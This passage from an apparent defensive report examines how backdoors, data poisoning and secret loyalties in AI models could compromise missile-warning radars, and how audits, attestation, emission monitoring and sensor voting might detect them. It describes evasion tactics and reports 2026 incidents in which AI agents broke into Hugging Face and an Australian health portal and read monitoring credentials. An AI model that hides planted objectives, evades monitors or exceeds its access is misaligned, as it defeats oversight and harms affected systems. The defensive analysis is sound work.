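Inspectors can also search the training data for examples that taught the model hidden behaviour. TrojAI left this method out because buyers often receive a finished model without its training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filtering the data for poisoned examples and recording where each part of it came from.

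Lamerton and Roger tested a data audit on the conversations they had used to plant loyalties. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were, and at about 3%, one of the three was.

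These numbers are very small. A sample of 100 conversations at the highest level would contain about 12 or 13 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave most of them a lower rating. One correct alarm could still be enough to start an investigation.

Real attacks may use far less poisoned data. If the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment described earlier were of average length, the largest model's training text contained about 156 million documents. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents would raise about 1.6 million false alarms. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to create harmful training data that look harmless to any monitor.

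The radar's owner has an easier task, since its archive of recorded echoes is much smaller. Engineers could compare each recorded launch with reports from other sensors and correct wrong labels. But a data audit cannot reveal a backdoor that somebody added directly to the weights after training.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can discover a planted objective without knowing what it is. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and did not discover it.

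Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

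| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus a tool that generates many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus a tool that alters internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool did not require access to the weights. This result is hard to compare with the 2025 exercise, where the only team without access to the weights failed, because the successful teams there also had the training data, and people rather than an agent did the investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often neglected a useful tool or drew the wrong conclusion from its results, so their findings reflect the agent's skill as much as the value of access to the weights.

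The training method also made a large difference. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on examples, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A state that planted a behaviour would presumably choose the training method that made it hardest to detect.

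A success rate that allows ten guesses is generous, because an inspector would have to investigate all ten. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

### Why secret loyalties are harder to find

To find a secret loyalty, inspectors have to guess whom the model serves, when it acts and what it does, because there is no fixed phrase or output to search for. They also have to distinguish the loyalty from the ordinary biases and mistakes of a clean model.

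Lamerton and Roger measured how much auditors had to know to detect the narrow loyalties described earlier. They used five kinds of questioning, with 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. Auditors never detected the loyalty when they knew only that the model might have one, or when they also knew what kind of conversation activated it. When they instead knew which politician the model favoured, the most successful technique detected the loyalty in 17% of answers from one model, and most techniques did much worse.

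Even when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the activating condition, its results could easily have led an inspector to identify the wrong model as the altered one. The auditor drew loyal behaviour from the smallest altered model in 40% of its conversations, but the original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70%.

Auditors could try every plausible combination and compare the results. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, they would need

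100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

Inspectors would also need to run similar tests on a clean model. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely suspects. The owner of a warning system could do this, since few countries would benefit from blinding it. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that use the model's weights, which might work better.

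The narrow loyalties in this study and the planted loyalties in *AuditBench* are laboratory demonstrations. No public experiment has shown a model that pursues a hidden party's interests across many kinds of situations, and nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed military model.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their definition, every efficient test must be almost equally likely to flag a backdoored model and an honestly trained one:

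probability of flagging a backdoored model − probability of flagging a clean model ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An inspector with unlimited time might still find the backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier, but only if the inspector cannot see the weights. Even an inspector who can submit inputs to both the original and the backdoored model cannot in practice find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption that signed software updates also rely on.

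Another result holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, those that use "random Fourier features" and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and patterns hidden in random data cannot be solved efficiently. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure requires.

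The result for an inspector who has the weights does not cover deep neural networks or modern language models. TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors, but the theorem means that a clean inspection cannot rule out one planted by a sufficiently skilled supplier.

The owner could supervise the training instead of searching the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the owner could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the supplier followed the procedure. This works best when the owner already knows how to train the model and only needs computing power. The radar's owner could train the small classifier without a supplier, but few governments could train a leading language model themselves.

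Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on the backdoors an attacker can plant by poisoning training data. The proof covers attackers who influence the model only through the labels on training examples. If such an attacker can teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

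Kaneko concedes that his result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be available only after an attack. The proof also does not cover suppliers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, so it does not contradict the 2022 theorem.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

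Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) partly answer the theorem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They prove that an owner can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. Whether this is possible depends on the correct answers to the model's task.

A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer f(x) follows a rule in which adding two inputs adds their answers. The owner wants the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger. Instead of giving x to the model, the owner picks a random input r and calculates

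f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the possible inputs form a suitable finite set, adding a random input r to the original input x makes x + r look completely random on its own, as r does. The model receives these two inputs instead of x, so an attacker's trigger in x never reaches it intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the chance that both of its answers are right is at least 98%, whatever x contained. The owner can repeat the calculation with different random inputs and take the most common result.

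No one knows of such a simple rule for distinguishing missiles from debris. Adding two radar echoes does not add their labels, so this calculation would not work at the radar site. The defence is currently more useful as a proof that detection is not always necessary than as a tool for warning systems.

### Testing AI in the field

Research published in 2026 found that a model and a chip can each pass inspection yet be compromised when they work together. Owners therefore have reason to test the complete equipment as well as its parts.

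DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, aims to create a permanent "red team" for battlefield AI, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The team is meant to start with AI-equipped ground and air vehicles that the military expects to use within a few years. It is to combine attacks on the AI models with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and physical deception, because an enemy could use them all together.

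Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team or a certification body for any organisation that uses AI in critical systems. For a warning radar, such a team could feed simulated echoes into the receivers and follow them through the tracking computers to the officer's screen. This would reveal faults that appear only when the parts are connected, but guessing a trigger would still be difficult.

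## Monitoring a system after it has been inspected

Even a perfect test of a radar site would cover only the software present that day, and somebody could replace that software later. Inspectors therefore need a record of the software they approved and a way to compare it with what the system is running at a later date.

### Hashing

The most common record is a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that is extremely hard to forge. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a code of 64 characters.

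Nobody can turn a hash back into the file it came from, so a treaty partner could keep the hash of the radar's tracking software without learning how the radar recognises missiles. The hash would still be slightly sensitive, because a partner who had stolen a copy of the software could use the hash to confirm that the copy was current.

If the hash is the same at the next inspection, the file is almost certainly unchanged. Mittelsteadt suggests that forging a match might take decades, but for SHA-256, a computer that tried a billion billion files per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. Some older functions are much weaker. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A cheating host could use such a weakness before the inspection to prepare a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash, so inspectors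 should insist on a current hash function.

A matching hash does not show that the original file was harmless, or that the computer is running only that file. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as completely as adding a new AI model. Files that hold settings and recorded tracks change all the time, so inspectors would have to leave them out of the comparison, and a host could hide a model among them.

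Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. It could miss a change that somebody quickly reversed. If the device checks once in each period, at a random moment, then for a short change

chance of catching the change ≈ time the change lasts ÷ time between checks

Daily checks would have about a 0.7% chance of catching a program that replaced the tracking software for ten minutes, and hourly checks would have about a 17% chance.

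The result also depends on which computer calculates the hash. A hidden program that controls the tracking computer can return the expected hash no matter what software is running.

### Secure start-up and attestation

Secure start-up tries to prevent this by checking each program before it runs. The first check comes from a small piece of code that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the processor. When a technician switches on one of the radar's tracking computers, the following happens:

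1. The permanent code checks that the firmware carries a valid digital signature from an approved supplier, then starts it.
2. The firmware checks the operating system in the same way and starts it.
3. The operating system checks the tracking program and, if engineers have set it up to do so, the file of model weights.

If a signature is wrong, the computer does not finish starting up. On many computers the checks end with the operating system, so they would not detect an altered AI model unless engineers had extended them to cover it.

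Attestation lets somebody outside the computer see what it loaded. At each step, the program already running measures the next one by calculating its hash, and sends the result to a separate security chip. The chip combines the measurements into a single record:

new record = hash of (old record followed by new measurement)

Software can add to this record but cannot erase anything from it until the computer restarts. A malicious program therefore cannot remove its own measurement, which entered the record before the program started.

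To check the computer, the owner's security office sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the record, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The office verifies the signature and compares the record with the value it expects for approved software. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report.

Nothing can measure the permanent code, because it runs first. The security office has to trust that code, the chip and its key without proof, which means trusting the companies that made them. That trust can be misplaced. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models relied on a test key for secure start-up, although the key was labelled as not to be trusted. An attacker who had the secret half of that key could get malicious software past the start-up check.

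A treaty partner has a harder decision, because the host could copy the key from a chip in its own radar and use it to sign false reports. The host would worry that a chip supplied by the partner could be used for spying. Many of the radar's 200 units may also be too old or too simple to have a security chip.

Attestation also covers only what the computer loads, not later changes to it. Eclypsium's demonstration showed that an attacker can alter a model's weights in memory after they are loaded. A start-up report would still contain the correct hash of the original weights. Nvidia replied, according to Scripps News, that strong memory protections can block this kind of attack.

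The owner could hash the weights again while they are in memory. Hashing at two gigabytes per second would take less than a millisecond for the radar's small classifier and about 18 seconds for a 35-gigabyte language model. But if the computer checks its own memory, a hidden program might falsify the result. Separate hardware could read the memory instead, although an attacker may be able to change the memory through the same connection.

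### Radio emissions as a check

Monitoring radio emissions avoids relying on the computer's own reports. A processor's clock switches circuits on and off millions or billions of times per second, which produces a radio signal at the clock's frequency. Different instructions draw different amounts of current, so the signal's strength varies with the program. A program that keeps repeating the same loop also produces weaker signals on either side of the clock's frequency:

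frequency of side signals = clock frequency ± (1 ÷ time per loop)

A loop that takes 10 millionths of a second produces side signals 100 kilohertz above and below the clock's frequency. Adding code that lengthens the loop to 11 millionths of a second moves them to about 91 kilohertz above and below it.

Engineers record a baseline of the signals from a computer they trust while it does its normal work. A receiver then compares live signals with the baseline and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The alarm does not identify the cause, so engineers would have to repeat the measurement, look for recent repairs or updates, and check the computer's files against their approved hashes.

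### The IDEA study

Mittelsteadt based his claim that this method detects malware more than 99% of the time on a study funded partly by DARPA. Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, recorded a trusted device and cut the recording into overlapping pieces, each about five millionths of a second long. Their software matched every piece of the live signal with the most similar piece of the recording, then calculated

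error = average of (live signal − closest match)²

A large error meant that the device was probably running unfamiliar code.

The main test used a circuit board with a simple processor and no operating system. The board ran three small programs while the researchers introduced ransomware, launched a network attack or slightly altered the program. They measured performance on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.0 that TrojAI used for backdoor detectors.

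| Program | Score: ransomware | Score: network attack | Score: altered program | False alarms accepted to catch every altered program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print Tokens | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | up to 1% |
| Replace | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.995 | up to 1% |
| Schedule | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.977 | up to 12% |

Mittelsteadt presents the 99% as the share of malware detected, but the study's headline figure is a score of this kind. The paper's summary claims 100% detection with less than 1% false alarms, which the altered version of Schedule contradicts. Of the three attacks, altering a program is the most like quiet sabotage of a radar. One alteration, for example, would stop a search program from reporting words that start with certain letters, much as altered tracking software might fail to report certain missiles. Only 22 of the 2,009 recorded runs included such an alteration.

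The antenna stood one, two or three metres from the board. Scores were almost the same at one and two metres, and fell to between 0.98 and 0.99 at three metres.

Khan and colleagues also tested controllers for a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm, placing a probe close to the circuit board. Their method made no mistakes in 25 clean and 25 attacked runs of each device. This is encouraging, but 25 clean runs per device are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 10%.

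A board running Linux was harder to monitor because the operating system's own activity varied. Nearly perfect detection required insertions of about 800 instructions, compared with about 200 on the simpler board. For this comparison, the researchers spliced pieces of another program's signal into their recordings instead of running real malware.

### Later tests

Much of the same team tested a different method under more varied conditions in *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019). They recorded a baseline on one circuit board and used it to monitor 30 boards of the same type without a mistake. They had to correct for small differences between the boards' clocks, because without the correction 13 of the 30 boards set off false alarms almost constantly. The correction also mattered during a 24-hour test, when the clock drifted by less than one part in a million, probably because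 the building's thermostat changed the room temperature.

The results were slightly less perfect in longer trials. The monitor raised 3 false alarms in 1,000 clean runs of the syringe pump, and detected just over 98% of attacks on a robotic arm. If every unit at the radar site received one check a minute, a false-alarm rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce

200 units × 1,440 checks per day × 0.003 = 864 false alarms per day

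Engineers could wait for several alarms in a row before investigating, but this would delay detection and would not help if a lasting change in temperature was causing the alarms.

The best independent support comes from a defence-funded South Korean study, *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers monitored a Raspberry Pi, a small commercial computer with a four-core processor. Each core ran a different ordinary task, one of which was a small neural network. The researchers then started an unfamiliar program on each core in turn, and their monitor scored above 0.995 on all four.

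The team used a new method rather than repeating IDEA, and tested it on only one kind of unfamiliar program. The method also needed much closer access. The team placed fine probes directly over the chip after a mapping process that took about ten hours for this type of chip. They also fixed the clock at a single speed. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that opening a military device for every measurement would be inefficient and might break rules on electromagnetic shielding, so they suggest building measurement ports into new equipment.

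Measurements of power use have produced weaker results. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* reports detecting 93.2% of recordings from altered firmware at a 1% false alarm rate, and 97.1% at a 5% rate. All the recordings came from one device in one session.

### Conditions at a radar site

Faint signals are difficult to measure at a radar. Khan and colleagues added artificial noise to see how much their method could tolerate. The score fell from 0.996 when the signal was 100 times as powerful as the noise to 0.95 at 10 times and 0.67 at about three times. Their receiver could filter out interference far from the clock's frequency, but a strong radar pulse might overload it. Military equipment also often has metal shielding to keep its emissions from spies, and this would weaken the signals a monitor needs. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues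 tested only plastic enclosures.

Mittelsteadt points out that chips' emissions change as they wear out. A 24-hour test reveals little about how they will change over the decades that a warning radar may operate. The owner could record a new baseline every year, but if somebody had tampered with the computer since the last one, the new baseline would include the effects of the tampering.

Software updates cause the same problem more often. An approved update can change the emissions enough to require a new baseline, so engineers might blame the update for an alarm that malware had caused. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recommend confirming that a device is clean, for example by attestation, before using it to update the baseline. At the radar site, engineers could install each update on a spare computer in a secure laboratory, record that computer's emissions and use them as the baseline for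 the working computers. But if the supplier had hidden malicious code in the update, as in the SolarWinds attack, the baseline would include that code's emissions too.

If a hidden model was already running when engineers recorded the baseline, any monitor that compares the system with that baseline would treat the compromised state as normal. It might even raise an alarm when somebody removed the model.

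A dormant covert program is also difficult to detect. It still has to check for its trigger, but this may take only a few instructions. The check is easier to detect if it runs on every pass of a loop, because it then changes the side signals. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues detected a two-line addition to the soldering iron's main loop in all 25 attacked runs. An attacker could respond by making the program check only once an hour.

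AI models complicate monitoring further because the amount of computation they do can vary with the data. The radar's declared classifier does the same two million calculations for every track, so its emissions should be fairly regular. A language model in the fusion centre would work for longer on a long report than on a short one, so its baseline would have to cover many more cases. Even ordinary programs are hard to cover fully. Khan and colleagues note that one with 20 nested two-way choices can have more than a million possible paths.

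An undeclared model that started running would probably be easy to detect, since it would add a large amount of unfamiliar computation. A backdoor in the declared classifier would be much harder to detect. The altered model would do the same calculations in the same order with different numbers, so a monitor like IDEA would probably not flag it.

### Detection delays in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show how long organisations can take to notice an AI agent inside a computer network. On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face itself detected the attack and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

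OpenAI took longer to work out that its own agents had carried out the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI asked whether it was among the victims. On 19 July, OpenAI traced an intrusion in its own network and began cancelling the affected passwords and keys. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of Hugging Face's own passwords and keys, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised, nine days after the attack began, that the two intrusions were the same incident.

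OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's network, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This is a good reason to keep a monitor separate from the system it watches. OpenAI claims in its technical report that safeguards it already used in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

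The other incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was looking for information about medical spending as part of an internal test. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems did not detect the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in August while looking for misaligned behaviour by its models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

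A monitor at a radar site would be of little use if its alarms took as long to reach the right people as OpenAI's warning to Australia did after its agent got into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI notified Australia only on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's cyber defence agency did not hear of the intrusion until 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian.

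Unusual activity should be easier to notice at an isolated radar than on either of these networks, which were connected to the internet and handled far more varied traffic. But officers have only minutes to judge a warning. If a warning centre took nine days to learn that somebody had tampered with a radar, its officers would trust that radar's data the whole time, including during any attack.

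## Comparing independent sensors and links

Officers would depend less on a compromised radar if other sensors covered the same part of the sky. By comparing the sensors' readings, a warning centre can sometimes discover that one is wrong, or still work out the right answer, without knowing which part somebody tampered with.

### Two kinds of sensor

The American rule that two independent sensors must confirm an attack works best when the sensors rely on different physics. Specialists call this kind of confirmation dual phenomenology, although Hays notes that the term does not appear in unclassified US government documents. Something that fools a satellite's heat sensor will probably not fool a radar. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 apparently began when a satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Sunlight produces no radar echo, and Soviet ground radars later detected no missiles.

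A comparison also helped in the training-tape accident of 9 November 1979. Officers checked with the warning sites and learned that neither satellites nor radars had detected any missiles. They had already convened a conference to assess the threat, but they did not convene the next one, which would have coordinated a response.

The officers' comparison worked because it bypassed the computer displaying the false attack. A training tape can imitate satellite and radar reports together, so a two-sensor rule inside that computer might have accepted the attack as real. A hidden program in the fusion centre could also fake both sets of reports, so officers need a separate way to reach the sensor sites.

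Comparing only two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the satellite reports a launch and the radar reports nothing, a rule that requires both to agree would block the alert. An attacker who controlled one sensor could therefore hide a real attack, but could not fake one.

The same trade-off applies to accidental errors. In the table below, each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false warning on a day with no attack and a 5% chance of missing a real attack. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

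| Rule for raising an alert | Chance of a false warning | Chance of missing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any three of five sensors | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Five sensors do better than one on both counts, but many places are covered by fewer than five. The United States has closed south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays reports that analysts fear an enemy could exploit the gap. Officers might have to judge a missile from the south on satellite data alone, at least for longer than they would with those radars.

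### Five sensors, two of them corrupted

Suppose five sensors measure the height of the same object, and an attacker controls two of them. The three uncorrupted sensors report 299, 300 and 302 kilometres, and the two corrupted ones both report 120. The average is about 228 kilometres, which is far too low. Even one corrupted sensor could push the average as far as the attacker wanted. The median, or middle value, is 299. As long as no more than two sensors are corrupted, the median falls within the range of the uncorrupted readings. If the attacker takes over a third sensor and makes it report 120 as well, the median becomes 120.

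In general, recovering the right value when s sensors are corrupted requires

number of sensors ≥ 2s + 1

With only 2s sensors, half of them could report one value and half another. Either half might be the corrupted one, and no calculation could determine which.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that the same limit applies to sensors that track a changing system. The sensors may measure different things, such as distance and speed, if known equations connect them. For almost all such systems, the true state can be recovered whenever fewer than half the sensors are corrupted. The false readings can have any value, and tampering with a sensor's link counts as corrupting the sensor.

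The proof assumes that measurements contain no random error and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Real radar measurements contain errors, so an attacker could probably shift a reading slightly without anyone noticing.

Detecting corruption takes fewer sound sensors than correcting it. Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2017), in *Linear system security*, define a system's security index as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must control to avoid certain detection. If the index is d, then in the absence of random errors

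- the centre can detect any attack on fewer than d sensors
- the centre can also correct any attack on fewer than d ÷ 2 sensors

In one example, a system with seven sensors and an index of five can detect attacks on up to four sensors and correct attacks on up to two. The index can be smaller than the number of sensors because some events affect only some of the sensors. If only five of the seven sensors covered the northern sky, an attacker who controlled those five could hide a missile there.

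A satellite and a radar that both cover a missile have an index of two, so comparing them can reveal that one is corrupted but cannot correct its reading. The five height sensors have an index of five. If the attacker controlled four of them, the centre would still notice that the fifth disagreed, but would not know which reading to trust.

Large networks are harder to analyse. Fawzi and colleagues' most reliable method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. Five sensors form only 32 sets, including the empty one, while the more than 300 sensors that feed NORAD's Pathfinder tool form over 10⁹⁰. Fawzi and colleagues also describe a much faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of suspect sensors, but it can fail where the slower one would succeed.

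### Seven command centres that must agree

The five-sensor calculation assumes that an honest fusion centre receives every reading. If the fusion centre might be compromised, the owner could set up several centres and have them compare conclusions. But a dishonest centre could send different messages to different centres.

In one hypothetical example, seven centres, two of them dishonest, tell one another whether their data show an attack. Three of the honest centres say yes and two say no. The dishonest ones both say yes to some of the honest centres and no to the rest. Some honest centres therefore count five to two that there is an attack, while others count four to three that there is not, even though they have all counted correctly.

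In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many centres, or nodes, can prevent this. An American missile-defence command helped pay for the research. If nodes send ordinary unsigned messages, agreement among the honest ones despite f dishonest ones requires

number of nodes ≥ 3f + 1

Three nodes cannot reliably agree if even one of them sends false messages. Suppose node A reports an attack to node B, but node C reports that A sent it a message saying there was none. Either C's report is false or A sent two different messages, and B cannot determine which.

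Seven nodes can cope with two dishonest ones by repeating what they have heard:

1. A node sends its report to the other six.
2. Each of the six tells the other five what it received.
3. Each node passes those messages on to the four nodes that have not yet handled them.
4. Each node works back through all the copies and takes the majority version at every stage.

This takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages for one node's report, or 1,092 for all seven. The honest nodes all end up with the same list of seven reports, so they reach the same conclusion if they apply the same rule to it.

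The method assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. Jamming could break the first assumption. The centres can also agree on a false conclusion. If all seven relied on one compromised radar, they could all accept its report of a missile that did not exist.

Signed messages remove the need for 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f dishonest ones. A dishonest node cannot alter another node's signed report undetected, and if it signs two contradictory reports, the others can compare them and expose it. Lamport and colleagues showed that honest nodes can then agree regardless of how many nodes are dishonest. This protection fails if the attacker steals other nodes' signing keys or controls the computers that use them.

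### When the parts share a weakness

Both formulas hold only if the number of corrupted parts stays within a limit, so the owner also needs to know how likely several are to be corrupted at once. Suppose each sensor or node has a 5% chance of containing a planted program. Three corrupted parts would exceed the limit for five sensors or seven nodes.

| System | Chance of three or more corrupted parts if each is independent | Chance if all share one chip that has a 5% chance of being compromised |
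|---|---|---|
| Five sensors | 0.12% | 5% |
| Seven nodes | 0.38% | 5% |

If the five sensors share a chip, they are no safer than one sensor. Even a 1% chance of that chip being compromised would be a greater danger than the chance of three separate compromises.

A supplier that built three of the five sensors could corrupt a majority by itself. To tolerate one dishonest supplier, the owner should buy no more than two of the five sensors, or two of the seven nodes, from any one company. The same limit applies to sensors or nodes that share a chip, compiler or AI model, because products from different companies may contain the same component.

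Separate suppliers can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. Each program had to judge from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Most of the programs rarely failed in a million tests, but several would fail on the same test far more often than chance would explain. Similarly, if two companies trained AI radar classifiers on the same poisoned recordings, both classifiers might learn the same backdoor.

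If a hundred small missile-tracking satellites run identical software, a flaw in that software could affect them all, so the move to such networks may add fewer independent sensors than satellites. According to Hays, it is also unresolved how much weight a warning centre should give to lower-quality data from these networks.

AI that combines sensor data could create another shared weakness. Saltini and colleagues expect warning systems to use AI this way, and Hays warns that an enemy could poison the AI's training data or manipulate data that allies share. A backdoor in the model that combines the data could make all five sensors useless even if nobody had tampered with them. The owner could reduce this risk by also running a simple comparison on a separate computer. A rule that requires three of five sensors to agree takes only a few lines of code, which an inspector could read in full.

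### Test targets

Comparing sensors is harder in parts of the sky that only one radar covers. The owner can still test that radar with simulated echoes, as a red team would, but at unpredictable times during normal use. This directly tests for a program that deletes tracks.

Satellites provide another test, because warning radars also track them and their orbits are known in advance. A radar that stopped reporting a known satellite would need investigation. But a program that deleted only missiles would pass this test, so the owner would also need simulated missiles that the program could not distinguish from real ones. Even then, the program could go undetected if it activated only on a trigger that the tests did not include.

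Officers could mistake a realistic simulated missile in a working radar for a real attack, as happened with a training simulation in 1979. To prevent this, a separate computer could keep the secret schedule of tests and remove the test tracks before officers see them. That computer would need strong protection, since anyone who controlled it could label a real attack as a test.

### Secret changes to a signal

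Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied attacks that replay old recordings, as Stuxnet did. They proposed adding a small random signal, which the attacker does not know, to the system. Engineers often call this signal a watermark. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) reports that such a signal can expose a replay. Fresh readings should show the signal's effects, while an old recording will not.

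A radar could do something similar by varying its pulses in a secret pattern. Suppose the pattern has 100 steps, each either +1 or −1, and the centre calculates

score = sum of (each secret step × the matching step in the echo)

A perfect fresh echo scores 100. A recording made with a different random pattern would match about half the steps by chance, so its score would average zero and usually fall between −20 and +20. If the centre accepted only scores of 50 or more, a recording would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Noise lowers the scores of real echoes, so a working radar might need a longer pattern.

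The signal processor usually has to know the pattern to find the echoes. A program hidden in the processor could give a false echo the correct pattern, so the watermark mainly protects against recordings introduced before that point. The watermark also cannot reveal a deleted echo, because there is nothing left to check, so test targets are better for detecting deletions.

An infrared satellite sends out no pulses that its operators could vary, but they might change the sensor's aim slightly at secret times and check that the image shifts by the right amount.

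### False data that match normal operation

No program can detect coordinated false data by analysing the readings alone if those readings are exactly what the system could have produced normally. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved this for an attacker who knows exactly how the system works and what state it is in. For example, a compromised set of sensors might send a warning centre data that match a quiet sky in every detail.

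Checking readings over time makes such an attack much harder. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) shows that checking readings at a single instant cannot detect tampering with the physical process. A check over time can use the laws of motion. Once a missile's engine stops, gravity largely determines its path above the atmosphere, so a track that suddenly changes direction is suspicious. The attacker would have to keep the false data consistent with physics at every moment and from every sensor's position.

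An owner cannot rely on a watermark to expose every attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that their all-knowing attacker could avoid detection without learning the secret signal. This does not contradict Mo and Sinopoli's result, which concerns an attacker who replays old data. Watermarks can still be useful because real attackers do not know everything about a system.

Adding a sensor solves the problem if the attacker cannot control it and its reading would differ between the true situation and the false one. For example, an infrared satellite with its own link to the warning centre could reveal a launch that a compromised radar had hidden. A second radar with the same blind spot would add nothing, and one that used the same compromised tracking software might add very little. A secret helps only if the attacker can neither learn it nor send data that preserve its effects. The equipment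 under test should therefore not store the secret unless it needs the secret to work.

Fawzi and colleagues showed that engineers can often adjust the controls of a physical process, such as one in a factory, so that it tolerates the greatest possible number of corrupted sensors. A warning centre cannot control an enemy missile's flight, so it can only add, move or improve its sensors.

### False disagreements and lost time

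More sensors also produce more disagreements that have nothing to do with sabotage. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of a wrong reading each day, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 2% with two sensors, 5% with five and 18% with twenty. Officers might start to ignore disagreements if nearly all of them were harmless. A rule chosen in advance, such as accepting a reading when three out of five sensors agree on it, would at least save officers from debating each disagreement during an attack.

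The computers need little time to compare reports. Three rounds of messages between the seven nodes would add about three-quarters of a second of travel time, even if every message went through a satellite in high orbit. But waiting for a radar to confirm a satellite's warning can take minutes, a substantial part of the time officers have.

### Tolerating a compromise

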